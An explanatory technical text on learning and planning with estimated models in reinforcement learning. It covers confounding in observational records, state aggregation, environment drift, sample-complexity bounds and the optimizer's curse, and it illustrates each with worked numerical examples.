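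The training objective can also favour a wrong model, a problem analysed in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025). A simple version of the objective draws one next state from the model and squares the difference between its value and that of the recorded next state. Suppose the true next state is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the model assigns probability p to the state worth 10. The two draws disagree with probability 0.4p + 0.6(1 − p), and each disagreement adds 100 to the loss, so the expected loss is 60 − 20p, which is lowest at p = 1. Even with unlimited data and the true model (p = 0.6) among the options, training therefore converges to a model that always predicts the state worth 10, giving a predicted value of 10 instead of 6.

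This happens because the loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions, here 100p(1 − p), so minimizing it favors models that are too certain. Voelcker and colleagues subtract an estimate of this variance. In the example, the corrected loss is (10p − 6)² + 24, which is lowest at the true value of 0.6. In their tests on small random MDPs, the correction gave the lowest value errors except when the environment was nearly deterministic. It clearly improved the MuZero-style objective on simulated humanoid control but made less difference on a simulated dog. The usual deterministic version of MuZero avoids the problem because models that predict a single next state have no such variance.

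Decision-focused learning trains the model on the policy loss itself. That loss changes only when the plug-in policy switches to a different action, so small changes to the model usually give the training procedure no signal. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on the discounted number of visits that the optimal policy makes to each state-action pair in the predicted model, scored with the true rewards. Those visits may be impossible under the true transitions, so a wrong model can score better than the right one. The paper therefore adds a penalty for visits that violate the true transitions.

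On cartpole, the best variant of the method reduced the policy loss to about 3, compared with about 10 for an earlier decision-focused method and 45 for fitting the model first and planning afterwards. On an inventory problem it improved the result only modestly, because the ordinary approach already did well. For the inventory problem and a grid task, the method also uses the true parameters of every training example. A company might have these for many past problems if it has since learned the demand in each, but an analyst with one set of records from one unknown environment would not.

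Other recent systems use weaker information. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-JEPA*, observe that the candidate action whose predicted result looks closest to the goal can turn out worse than an alternative, and they train the model to rank candidates using the outcomes of executed ones. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, have a language-model agent list what it needs to know before acting, and they build the training targets from that list. They report better results than from training the agent to predict its next observation. All of these methods change which errors the model makes, but the model still inherits any flaws in its training data.

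### When the records describe a different environment

Suppose half of the patients with a disease are severe cases, but severity isn't recorded. A drug raises the probability of survival from 0.90 to 0.95 in mild cases and from 0.50 to 0.60 in severe ones, so every patient is better off with it. Doctors can see how ill each patient is, and they give the drug to 10 percent of mild cases and 90 percent of severe ones. Among 2,000 patients, the expected numbers of survivors are as follows.

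| | Mild (unrecorded) | Severe (unrecorded) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 95 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 635 of 1,000 |
| No drug | 810 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 860 of 1,000 |

The analyst sees only the last column, which shows a survival rate of 0.635 with the drug and 0.86 without it, so the plug-in policy is to treat no one. In reality, treating everyone gives a survival rate of 0.775 and treating no one gives 0.70, so the policy loss is 0.075. The rate under the doctors' existing practice is about 0.75. A hospital that adopted the plug-in policy would expect survival to rise to 0.86 but would see it fall to 0.70.

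More data make this worse in one respect, because the analyst becomes very confident in the wrong estimates. With a million records, both standard errors are below 0.001. Testing on held-out records doesn't reveal the error, because those patients received their treatment in the same way and the model therefore predicts their survival almost perfectly.

Severity is a confounder, an unrecorded cause of both the treatment and the outcome. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) argues that data from an unknown behaviour policy almost always contain confounders. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and little of this reaches the database. This confounding can't arise when the learner picks the actions using only the recorded state, which is one reason results for generative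 sampling don't carry over to hospital records.

### Replies to confounding and their limits

The most direct fix is to add the missing cause to the state. With severity recorded, the analyst compares patients within each of the first two columns and finds that the drug helps both groups. But each group has fewer patients. The estimate for untreated severe patients is now based on 100 people, and the estimated benefit of 0.10 in severe cases has a standard error of about 0.05. More importantly, the fix requires that someone recorded the cause. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, give the example of a published diabetes model whose state is a blood-sugar measure and omits kidney function, which affects both the patient's course and the recommended treatment.

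Adding earlier states to the current one can help when a patient's history reveals the hidden cause. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest choosing how much history to add by testing whether the past still predicts the next state once the current state is known. If it does, they advise against their own method and recommend better measurement or a model with hidden states. But passing the test does not rule out confounding. If the hidden cause depends only on the current state, the recorded process can satisfy the Markov property exactly while its estimated transition probabilities are wrong.

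Causal assumptions can replace the missing measurement. An instrument is a factor that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through that change. Suppose patients are randomly assigned to one of two doctors, and the choice of doctor is the instrument. The first doctor treats as described above, and the second treats 30 percent of mild cases instead of 10 percent. The second doctor therefore gives the drug to 60 percent of patients instead of 50 percent and has a survival rate of 0.7525 instead of 0.7475. Dividing the difference in survival by the difference in treatment gives 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. This is the drug's benefit in mild cases, the only ones the doctors treat differently, but the average benefit over all patients is 0.075. The analyst can't prove from the records that the choice of doctor affects survival only through the drug, and has to argue for it from other knowledge.

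Another approach uses proxies, which are recorded variables that carry some information about the hidden cause. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object that these methods require an assumption about the hidden variables that data can't verify, and that estimation is statistically hard even when the assumption holds.

Sensitivity analysis computes a range instead of a single number. The simplest version assumes only that survival rates lie between 0 and 1. If everyone had received the drug, 0.635 of the half who got it would have survived, along with anywhere from none to all of the other half, so the overall survival rate would lie between 0.318 and 0.818. If no one had received it, the rate would lie between 0.43 and 0.93. Namkoong and colleagues note that such ranges, which Charles Manski introduced in 1990, are too wide to show which action is better.

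Narrowing the range requires assuming a limit on the confounding. In the model that Bruns-Smith and Zhou use, knowing the hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most a factor Λ. In the drug example, the odds are 1 to 1 for a patient of unknown severity, 9 to 1 for a severe case and 1 to 9 for a mild one, so the correct factor is 9. The analyst doesn't know the correct factor and has to choose a value for Λ.

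| Assumed Λ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if no one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.635 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 0.476 to 0.726 | 0.790 to 0.895 |
| 9 | 0.353 to 0.797 | 0.478 to 0.922 |
| no limit | 0.318 to 0.818 | 0.430 to 0.930 |
| True value | 0.775 | 0.700 |

For any Λ below about 2.6, the two ranges don't overlap, and the analysis supports withholding the drug. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an estimate with a narrow range as trustworthy despite the confounding, which is true only if the assumed limit is right. At Λ = 2, the range for treating no one is quite narrow and excludes the true rate. At Λ = 9, both ranges contain the truth but overlap too much to support either action. Sensitivity analysis can therefore keep the analyst from trusting a bad policy here without identifying the good one, and collecting more of the same records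 would not narrow the ranges.

Analysts can set the limit by comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of lung cancer prevention, where an unrecorded cause more important than smoking is very unlikely. This works when the records contain the main causes, so it would fail in the drug example, where the main cause is missing from them.

The problem is harder with a sequence of decisions because errors in the odds multiply. A factor of 1.2 per decision becomes about 38 over 20 decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and they obtain useful ranges by assuming that confounding affects only one of them, such as the first antibiotic decision when a patient arrives at the hospital. Bruns-Smith and Zhou instead assume that the hidden cause is independent of the past given the current state,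 which excludes lasting differences between patients such as socioeconomic status. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow the hidden cause to persist, but their ranges are hard to compute exactly, so they use approximations. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) shows that the error in the estimated value can be arbitrarily large if the confounding has no limit.

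### States that merge unlike situations

The drug records merge mild and severe patients into one state. A new treatment policy doesn't change how many patients arrive severely ill, so each action still has one correct survival rate. When the policy does affect the mix of mild and severe patients, no single rate is correct.

Repairs to the worn machine from the previous section, for example, work with probability 0.9 under light wear and 0.3 under heavy wear. If 80 percent of the logged repairs were on lightly worn machines, the estimated success rate converges to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which is right only for a policy that repairs the same mix of machines. Randomising the decisions would remove confounding in the drug example, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the estimate would then be right only for the mix of wear that random repairs produce.

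Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) analyze the general case in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The frequencies for a merged state estimate a weighted average of the original states' rows, with each state weighted by its share of the samples. The samples can depend on one another because earlier transitions influence which original state the learner is in. Standard results on sample sizes assume independence, so they don't apply directly, but Starre and colleagues show that a different kind of inequality still guarantees convergence to the weighted average.

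The weights matter little if the states merged together are similar. Let η be the largest difference, between any two states merged together, in a reward or in the probability of reaching a given merged state. With n merged states, planning in the weighted average loses at most 2η(1 + γ(n − 1))/(1 − γ)², whatever the weights. For γ = 0.9, two merged states and η = 0.001, that is 0.38 out of a maximum value of 10. For the two degrees of wear, η is 0.6 and the bound is 228, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum value.

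Merging states that look equivalent for decision-making can still prevent an algorithm from learning a good policy. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs a short chain of states that a planner with the true model could merge with little loss. R-Max, an algorithm that tries each action a set number of times before using its estimate, samples the merged state only from positions that don't lead directly to the goal. It then estimates the probability of reaching the goal as zero and keeps making mistakes without limit.

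The remedy is again to define states more finely, which leaves fewer observations for each state-action pair. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that an algorithm can learn to group detailed observations in a way that keeps the Markov property. The algorithm can only group what the sensors have recorded, so it can't separate two degrees of wear that look identical in the log.

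### Change over time

If the environment changes while the records accumulate, the frequencies converge to an average over the whole period. Suppose repairs worked with probability 0.9 until a change of supplier, and now work with probability 0.2. A log with equal numbers of repairs from both periods gives an estimate of 0.55. Repairing is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.311, so the plug-in policy repairs the worn machine, although the owner should now leave it running. The policy loss is 1.09 out of an optimal value of 5.00. Adding older records to the log would move the estimate further from the truth.

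Using only recent records removes the bias but leaves fewer observations. If the owner used the ten most recent repairs, they would see four or more successes about 12 percent of the time, and would then repair by mistake. The owner also has to know when the change happened. The same problem is worse with market data, since other traders can cause the change.

*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) studies a learner that has old records from a possibly different environment and can also act in the current one. How much the records help depends on their coverage and on how much the environment has changed. Acting in the current environment lets the learner detect changes that the old records can't reveal. Even with this new data, an old model may be a poor starting point. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*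 (2025) argues that a model fitted closely to the situations its own policy visits is often acceptable while the task stays the same, but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes and the agent needs accurate predictions in other situations.

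## How many samples the estimate needs

A simulator that draws independent transitions from the true MDP avoids confounding, merged states and drift, leaving only sampling error. Under such generative sampling, theorists can calculate how much data the plug-in policy needs.

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions in each. The learner draws N transitions from each of the SA state-action pairs, for a total of SAN samples. Most of the theorems assume the rewards are known, because learning them takes far fewer samples than learning the transitions. The running example has S = 10,000, A = 5, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated policy loss of ε = 1, out of a maximum value of 10. Its model contains S²A = 5×10⁸ transition probabilities.

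### Estimating every row

The simulation lemma guarantees a loss of order ε if every transition row has an L1 error of at most (1−γ)²ε. *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a lecture by Jamieson, derives how many samples this takes. The L1 error of a row is the largest gap between the average label under the estimated row and under the true one, over all ways of labelling the possible next states +1 or −1. For one labelling, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent bounded observations can stray from its mean, gives a bound of order √(log(1/δ)/N), where δ is the tolerated probability of failure. But S states have 2^S labellings, and making the bound hold for all of them at once replaces log(1/δ) with a term of order S.

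The L1 error of a row is therefore of order √(S/N). Setting this equal to (1−γ)²ε gives N of order S/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for each state-action pair, and a total of order S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²), ignoring logarithms. The example needs about 10⁸ samples per pair and 5×10¹² in total, which is ten thousand times the number of transition probabilities.

### Averages are easier than rows

A planner uses a transition row only to average the values of the next states, and that average can be accurate even when the estimated row is not.

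Suppose one state-action pair leads to each of the 10,000 states with equal probability, and the learner draws 1,000 samples from it. About 90 percent of the states never appear in the sample, so their estimated probability is zero, and the L1 error of the row is about 1.81 out of a possible 2. With an error this large, the simulation lemma's bound is too loose to be useful. But if the values of the next states lie between 0 and 10, their average over the 1,000 samples has a standard error of at most 0.16.

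This gives a much cheaper bound on the error in the optimal value:

|V̂⋆(s) − V⋆(s)| ≤ γ/(1−γ) · max over (s,a) of | Σ (P̂(s′ | s,a) − P(s′ | s,a)) · V⋆(s′) |

The true optimal value function V⋆ does not depend on the sample, so the learner needs only an accurate average of V⋆ for each of the SA state-action pairs, and the bound no longer has to cover all 2^S labellings of the states. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a total of order SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, or 5×10⁸ in the example.

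That total is enough to estimate V⋆ accurately, but it doesn't guarantee an equally good policy. If the estimated value of every action is within Δ of the truth, a policy that picks the actions with the highest estimates can lose up to 2Δ/(1−γ), because it can lose up to 2Δ at every step of the horizon. Allowing for this raises the requirement to SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²), or 5×10¹⁰ samples. The sharper results avoid this extra loss by bounding the policy's true value directly.

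### Using the same data twice

The policy loss splits into the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy π⋆ and the amount by which it overvalues the plug-in policy π̂. The first part is easy to control, since π⋆ does not depend on the sample. The second part, with known rewards, equals

V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) = γ · Σ d(s,a) · Σ (P̂(s′ | s,a) − P(s′ | s,a)) · V̂⋆(s′),

where d(s,a) is the discounted number of visits that π̂ makes to the pair in the true MDP. The averages now involve the estimated value function V̂⋆, which the planner computed from the same transitions that produced P̂. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a function chosen after seeing the sample. In the example of the uniform row, a function equal to 10 on the states that appeared and 0 elsewhere has a sample average of 10 and a true average of about 0.95.

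The factor S would return if the bound had to hold for every possible function. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) avoids this by examining how the samples from one row can influence V̂⋆. The samples from a pair (s,a) affect the value of s, and they affect the values of other states only through the value of s.

Suppose the estimates for running the machine are exact and only the repair row is uncertain. If a worn machine has value u, the Bellman equation gives a good machine a value of (1 + 0.18u)/0.28, so the repair log affects that value only through u.

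Agarwal and colleagues therefore replace s with an absorbing state, one the process never leaves, and give it a reward of (1−γ)u per step so that its value is u. For any u fixed in advance, the values in this altered MDP are independent of the samples from (s,a), and the usual inequalities apply. If u equals V̂⋆(s), the altered MDP has the same values as the empirical one. The right u depends on the data, so the proof covers a grid of about 1/(1−γ)² candidates near V⋆(s). A small error in u has little effect, because changing u by x changes no state's value by more than x. In the running example, the proof has to cover about 100 values of u per state, compared with 2^10,000 labellings, and covering them introduces only a logarithm of the effective horizon into the bound.

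### Why the variance is small

The other reduction in the number of samples comes from a tighter dependence on the horizon. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, which is 1/(1−γ). Bernstein's inequality uses their variance, plus a term that shrinks faster as N grows. *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) uses the fact that this variance can't be large at every step.

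Let σ²(s) be the variance of the next state's value under a given policy. The variance of the whole discounted return satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

Var(return from s) = γ²σ²(s) + γ² · Σ P(s′ | s) · Var(return from s′)

The return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so its variance is at most 1/(1−γ)². That variance is spread over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, so σ² is typically of order 1/(1−γ). A machine might risk losing all its future reward at one step, but it can't run a new risk of that size at each of the next hundred steps.

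The error in one average is then of order √(1/((1−γ)N)). Adding it up over the horizon gives 1/√((1−γ)³N), and setting this equal to ε gives N of order 1/((1−γ)³ε²). In the running example, this means 1,000 samples per pair and 5×10⁷ in total, which is a tenth of the number of transition probabilities in the model and 100,000 times fewer samples than the argument from accurate rows gave.

### From 2013 to 2026

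Azar and colleagues proved this rate for estimating the optimal value. For the policy, they could prove it only when the tolerated loss is very small, because their argument required accurate values for many policies at once. Achieving such a small loss takes so many samples that the learner could estimate much of the model from them. The first method to reach the rate for larger losses, in 2018, did not use the plug-in approach, which raised the possibility that planning in an estimated model wastes data. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the plug-in approach also reaches the rate for larger losses, so the limitation came from the earlier proof.

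| Work | Largest loss covered | In the example | Smallest total sample covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | 1/√((1−γ)S) | 0.03 | 5×10¹⁰ |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 1/√(1−γ) | 3.2 | 5×10⁶ |
| Li and colleagues (2020) | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 5×10⁵ |
| Zurek and Chen (2026) | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 5×10⁵ |

The table ignores constants and logarithms. Learners need fewer samples when they tolerate a larger loss, so each extension of the range to larger losses provides a guarantee for learners with less data.

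*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) covers the full range, down to about ten samples per pair in the example, but it changes the algorithm. One version adds a small random amount to each reward before planning. This separates the best policy in the empirical MDP from policies that are nearly as good, which makes it easier to analyse. Another version uses a conservative planner. For problems with a fixed number of steps and separate transition probabilities at each step, the algorithm needed no change.

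Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove their bound without variance bounds. They treat the data as a large collection of "worlds", each containing one sampled transition for every combination of state, action and time step, and show that planning in the empirical MDP implicitly averages over these worlds. Their bound on the total number of samples is of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) · (log(1/δ) + SAε), up to logarithms. The proof is simpler, and the bound matches the best rate as δ goes to zero. In the running example, however, SAε is 50,000, so the second term dominates unless δ is below e^−50,000.

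*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) settled the question for the unmodified plug-in policy by proving that a total of order SA·log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples is enough for every ε up to 1/(1−γ). The logarithm contains neither ε nor the horizon because the proof uses two values of u instead of the grid.

Their argument measures how far a value u is from satisfying the Bellman equation at s under the true row:

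φ(u) = (u − r(s,a))/γ − Σ P(s′ | s,a) · V̂ᵤ(s′)

Here V̂ᵤ is the vector of values in the empirical MDP when s has value u, and a is the action taken in s. Let û be the value of s in the empirical MDP. Then φ(û) is the error the proof must bound, the difference between the averages under the estimated and true rows. If three of four repairs succeed in the machine example, û is 7.07 and φ(û) is 0.157. The function φ increases with u, since raising u by x raises the first term by x/γ and the average by at most x. So if û lies between two fixed numbers, φ(û) lies between the values of φ at those numbers. Zurek and Chen choose these numbers without using the samples from (s,a), and use Bernstein's inequality to show that û lies between them with high probability.

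### What the constant means

The theorem comes with an explicit constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy loss is at most

37 · √( log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³N) ).

The guarantee also covers any policy whose value in the empirical MDP is within 1/((1−γ)N) of the best, so the planner need not be exact. For the running example with δ = 0.05, a loss of at most 1 requires about 2.3×10⁷ samples per state-action pair, or 1.1×10¹² in total. This total is more than 2,000 times the number of transition probabilities, whereas the rate without its constant gave a total of one tenth the number of transition probabilities.

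Working out the constants for the two cheaper arguments as well changes the comparison between them.

| Argument | Order of the total | Example, constants and logs ignored | Example with constants, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row accurate | S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 5×10¹² | 5.6×10¹² |
| Accurate averages of V⋆, then 2Δ/(1−γ) | SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²) | 5×10¹⁰ | 1.2×10¹² |
| Zurek and Chen | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 5×10⁷ | 1.1×10¹² |

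At γ = 0.9, the sharp theorem improves little on Hoeffding's inequality, though it needs only a fifth as many samples as the simplest argument. Its advantage is larger with longer horizons, and at γ = 0.99 it needs over a thousand times fewer samples than the bound in the middle row. The guaranteed sample size also falls relative to the number of transition probabilities as the number of states grows. With five actions and the same γ, ε and δ, it is the smaller of the two once there are more than about 34 million states.

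The formula is therefore a poor way to choose a sample size, because it has to hold for the hardest MDP of a given size and its constant may be far from the best possible. For the worn machine, counted as two states with two actions each, the formula requires about 3.9 million samples of every pair to bring the loss down to 1.59, the loss from never repairing. But if the other rows are exact, 11 repairs lead to the right decision 97 percent of the time. The theorem does establish that, in the worst case, halving the tolerated loss takes four times the data and doubling the effective horizon takes eight times.

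### No method can do much better

Zurek and Chen prove a matching lower bound for non-adaptive sampling, in which the learner fixes the number of draws from each state-action pair in advance. In their hard MDPs, every state but one gives a reward of 1 per step. The remaining state gives no reward, and the process can't leave it. Most actions keep the process in its current state with probability γ and otherwise send it to the zero-reward state. Each rewarding state has one known action with a slightly higher probability of staying. One other state-action pair, unknown to the learner, has a higher probability still.

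With γ = 0.9 and the accuracy parameter ε set to 1, the three probabilities of staying are 0.90, 0.905 and 0.91. Missing the hidden action lowers the value of its state by 0.13. To tell 0.90 from 0.91, the learner needs about 900 samples just for the difference to equal one standard error. In general, the difference is (1−γ)²ε and the variance of one observation is about 1−γ. Dividing the variance by the squared difference gives 1/((1−γ)³ε²), the same rate as before. The learner has to do this for every state-action pair, since any of them could be the hidden one, and SA appears inside the logarithm because of the number of candidates.

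The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor, but that factor is very large. At γ = 0.9, the lower bound covers losses only up to 0.185. For a loss of 0.185 in the running example, the lower bound is 2.4×10⁵ samples, about five per pair, and the upper bound is 3.3×10¹³, more than 100 million times as many.

Azar and colleagues published a lower bound with the same formula in 2013, for learners that may also adapt their sampling, and both *Reinforcement Learning* and Jamieson's lecture present a bound of this type as settling how many samples are needed. Zurek and Chen report gaps in its proof. The proof assumes that a learner can ignore samples from other pairs when estimating the value of one, but those samples are informative in the MDPs it constructs. It also treats certain errors as independent when adaptive sampling can make them dependent. A separate lower bound from 2020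 covers adaptive learners, with log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ). Adaptive sampling may therefore save a logarithmic factor in the worst case, but it can't improve the dependence on S, A, the horizon or ε.

### Average reward

In the earlier leak example, no fixed number of samples could guarantee a good long-run average reward, because the plant never recovered from a leak. A guarantee requires assuming a limit on how slowly the environment recovers, and there are two common ways to set that limit.

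The diameter D is the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the worst pair of states. The span is the largest difference between two states in the total reward that an optimal policy collects above or below its long-run average, so it measures how much the starting state matters. It never exceeds the diameter. Suppose a crew now restarts the leaking plant after 2,000 steps on average. The risky action then earns 0.833 per step in the long run and the safe one 0.9, so missing the leak lowers the long-run reward by 0.067 per step instead of 0.9. The diameter is 10,000, because the plant takes that long on average to reach the broken state even when the owner always takes the risk. The span is only 1,800, the expected reward lost while waiting for the crew.

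Let H ≥ 1 be an upper bound on the span. Zurek and Chen show that a learner can find a policy within ε of the best average reward with order SAH·log(SA/δ)/ε² samples. The learner plans with a discount factor whose effective horizon grows in proportion to √(NH), so it must know H in advance. Removing the horizon from the logarithm helps here because, in the older bounds, a horizon that grows with the sample adds a factor of log N.

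Planning directly for average reward in the empirical MDP does not require such knowledge, but the number of samples needed becomes SAD·log(SA/δ)/ε², where D is the diameter. In the repaired plant, D is more than five times the span. If the plant has no crew, D is infinite and the direct method has no guarantee. Both rates match lower bounds for non-adaptive sampling, up to constants. The constant in the span result is 802, which is squared in the sample size, and Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise it.

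### When the loss falls faster

In all these results for finite MDPs, the guaranteed loss falls in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times the data. Linear-quadratic control is less sensitive to small model errors because its loss is proportional to the square of the error, as Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove in general.

In a simple example, the next state is bx + a plus random noise with variance 1, where x is the current state and a is the action, and the cost is x². The best action, −bx, cancels everything but the noise and gives an average cost of 1. A controller that uses an estimate b̂ chooses −b̂x instead, and its average cost is 1/(1 − (b − b̂)²). An error of 0.1 in the estimate therefore adds about 0.01 to the cost. With N samples, the error falls as 1/√N, so the extra cost falls as 1/N, and ten times the data reduces it to a tenth. If the error is 1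 or more, however, the cost grows without limit.

The extra cost is so small because the controller can adjust its action by any amount, and the cost curve is flat at its minimum. A finite MDP has discrete actions, so a small estimation error either leaves the policy unchanged or switches it to an action that is worse by a fixed amount. In any single finite MDP, the probability of such a switch eventually falls much faster than 1/√N. The 1/√N rate describes the worst case at each sample size, where the best and second-best actions are just close enough in value that N samples can't reliably distinguish them.

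### Equal sampling

Every upper bound for finite MDPs in this section assumes the same number of samples from each state-action pair. The totals of 5×10⁷ and 1.1×10¹² are each a per-pair requirement times the number of pairs, so extra samples at one pair can't make up for a shortage at another. If next-state values range from 0 to 10, the standard error of their average at a pair can be as large as 0.16 with 1,000 samples and 1.6 with ten, however many samples the learner has from other pairs.

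The hard MDPs in the lower bound show why this can't be avoided without further assumptions, because the state-action pair with ten samples may contain the best action. Fixed datasets rarely have nearly equal counts for every pair, and their guarantees depend on coverage as well as on the total number of observations.

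## Why planning favours state-action pairs with few observations

Suppose a hospital's records include 1,000 patients who received the standard treatment for a disease, of whom 800 survived. Three other patients received a rare treatment, and all three survived. The estimated survival rates are 80 and 100 percent, so the plug-in policy is to give everyone the rare treatment. If that treatment's true survival rate is 50 percent, half the patients would die when the hospital expected no deaths. The policy loss is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

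When the true survival rate is 50 percent, all three patients survive with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. With any other result, the estimate is 67 percent or less, and the planner chooses the standard treatment. One such rare treatment therefore leads to the wrong choice in one data set out of eight. With ten such treatments, each with three records, the probability that at least one has three survivors is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74 percent.

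Each of these estimates is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible data sets is the true rate. Yet with ten rare treatments, the plug-in policy's predicted survival rate averages 95 percent, while its true survival rate averages 58 percent. A hospital that ignored its data and kept the standard treatment would save 80 percent of its patients.

More records of the standard treatment would not help, because its estimate is already accurate. The result depends on the number of records for each rare treatment. In the table, the estimate for the standard treatment is fixed at exactly 80 percent, and ties go to the standard treatment.

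| Records per rare treatment | Chance that one misleads | Chance that at least one of ten misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 27% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 30 | 0.016% | 0.16% |

Underestimates do less damage here, because the policy should avoid a bad treatment anyway. They matter only when the rare treatment is actually better. If it saves 90 percent of patients, at least one of three dies with probability 27 percent, and the policy then misses an improvement of 0.10.

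### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their basic example, three alternatives are all truly worth zero, and each has an unbiased, normally distributed estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the alternative the analyst picks will on average turn out 0.85 worse than estimated.

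In the general case, the highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the best alternative, so its average is at least that alternative's true value. The chosen alternative's true value can't be higher than that. The forecast is therefore too high on average unless the estimates always identify a best alternative.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes the difference to an error in the original simulation and gives new figures. The results below are for three true values spaced a distance Δ apart.

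| Δ, in standard deviations | Average disappointment, 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At Δ = 1 the analyst picks the best alternative almost three-quarters of the time, yet the true value of the chosen alternative is still about half a standard deviation below its estimate on average. This shortfall can occur even when the analyst chooses correctly, because an alternative is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

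The optimizer's curse gets worse as the number of alternatives grows. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, puts the disappointment at about two standard deviations for 30 equally good alternatives.

In these examples all the estimates are equally noisy. When some are noisier than others, the noisiest tends to be the highest. Suppose ten alternatives are all truly worth zero, and nine of the estimates have a standard error of 0.1 while the tenth has a standard error of 1. The tenth estimate is the highest about 44 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for each of the others, and when it is the highest, it is about 0.9 too high on average. We would expect a standard error ten times as large from a hundredth of the data, so a planner that compares only the estimates will pick the alternative with the fewest records far more often than any other.

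Planning's bias towards rarely observed options is strongest when there are many of them and the noise in their estimates is large compared with the true differences in value. With only two equally good options, planning picks each half the time, however noisy one of the estimates is. It also rarely picks a very bad option, even when that option's estimate is noisy.

### Bias in estimated MDP values

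In an MDP, even the estimated value of a policy fixed in advance is biased, because value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) compares this bias with the bias from optimisation. It shows that for a fixed policy, when all the counts grow together, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard deviation only in proportion to 1/√n. With a reasonable amount of data, the bias is therefore small compared with the sampling noise.

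Optimisation adds a bias that shrinks slowly as the data grow. In one example, an MDP has one state and two actions, each with a true mean reward of zero. If each action is sampled n times and one sample has a standard deviation of 1, the higher of the two sample averages is 0.56/√n on average. This bias is of the same order as the noise, and a hundred times as much data reduces it only to a tenth.

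Mannor and colleagues tested this on a mail-order clothing company's records, which covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. At each mailing date the company chose whether to send a customer a catalogue. The customer was in one of 64 states, defined by how recently they had bought, how many items they had bought and the average price. The discount factor was 0.98 per mailing period. Mannor and colleagues used the model estimated from all the data as the true MDP and checked how well smaller samples reproduced it.

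The true value of the company's historical mailing policy was $28.54 per customer. The data was split into 250 samples of about 657,000 observations each, and the estimates from these samples averaged $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97. The 11-cent bias was not statistically significant.

They then computed the plug-in policy from a sample and evaluated it on the remaining data. With 1 percent of the data, the predicted value was about $2.10 too high, or about 6.3 percent of the true optimum of $33.59. The optimal policy was worth only about $5 more than the historical one, so a manager who relied on this forecast would greatly overestimate the gain from switching. The error arose even though the sample averaged nearly 13,000 observations per state-action pair, because purchases are so random that 13,000 mailings can still give a noisy estimate of profit.

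In another set of tests, each plug-in policy came from 20 percent of the data. Its predicted value was too high by 1.59 percent of the optimum on average, and the policy loss was 0.87 percent. The loss was smaller than the prediction error, as in the two-action example, where the predicted value is too high but the loss is zero because the actions are equally good.

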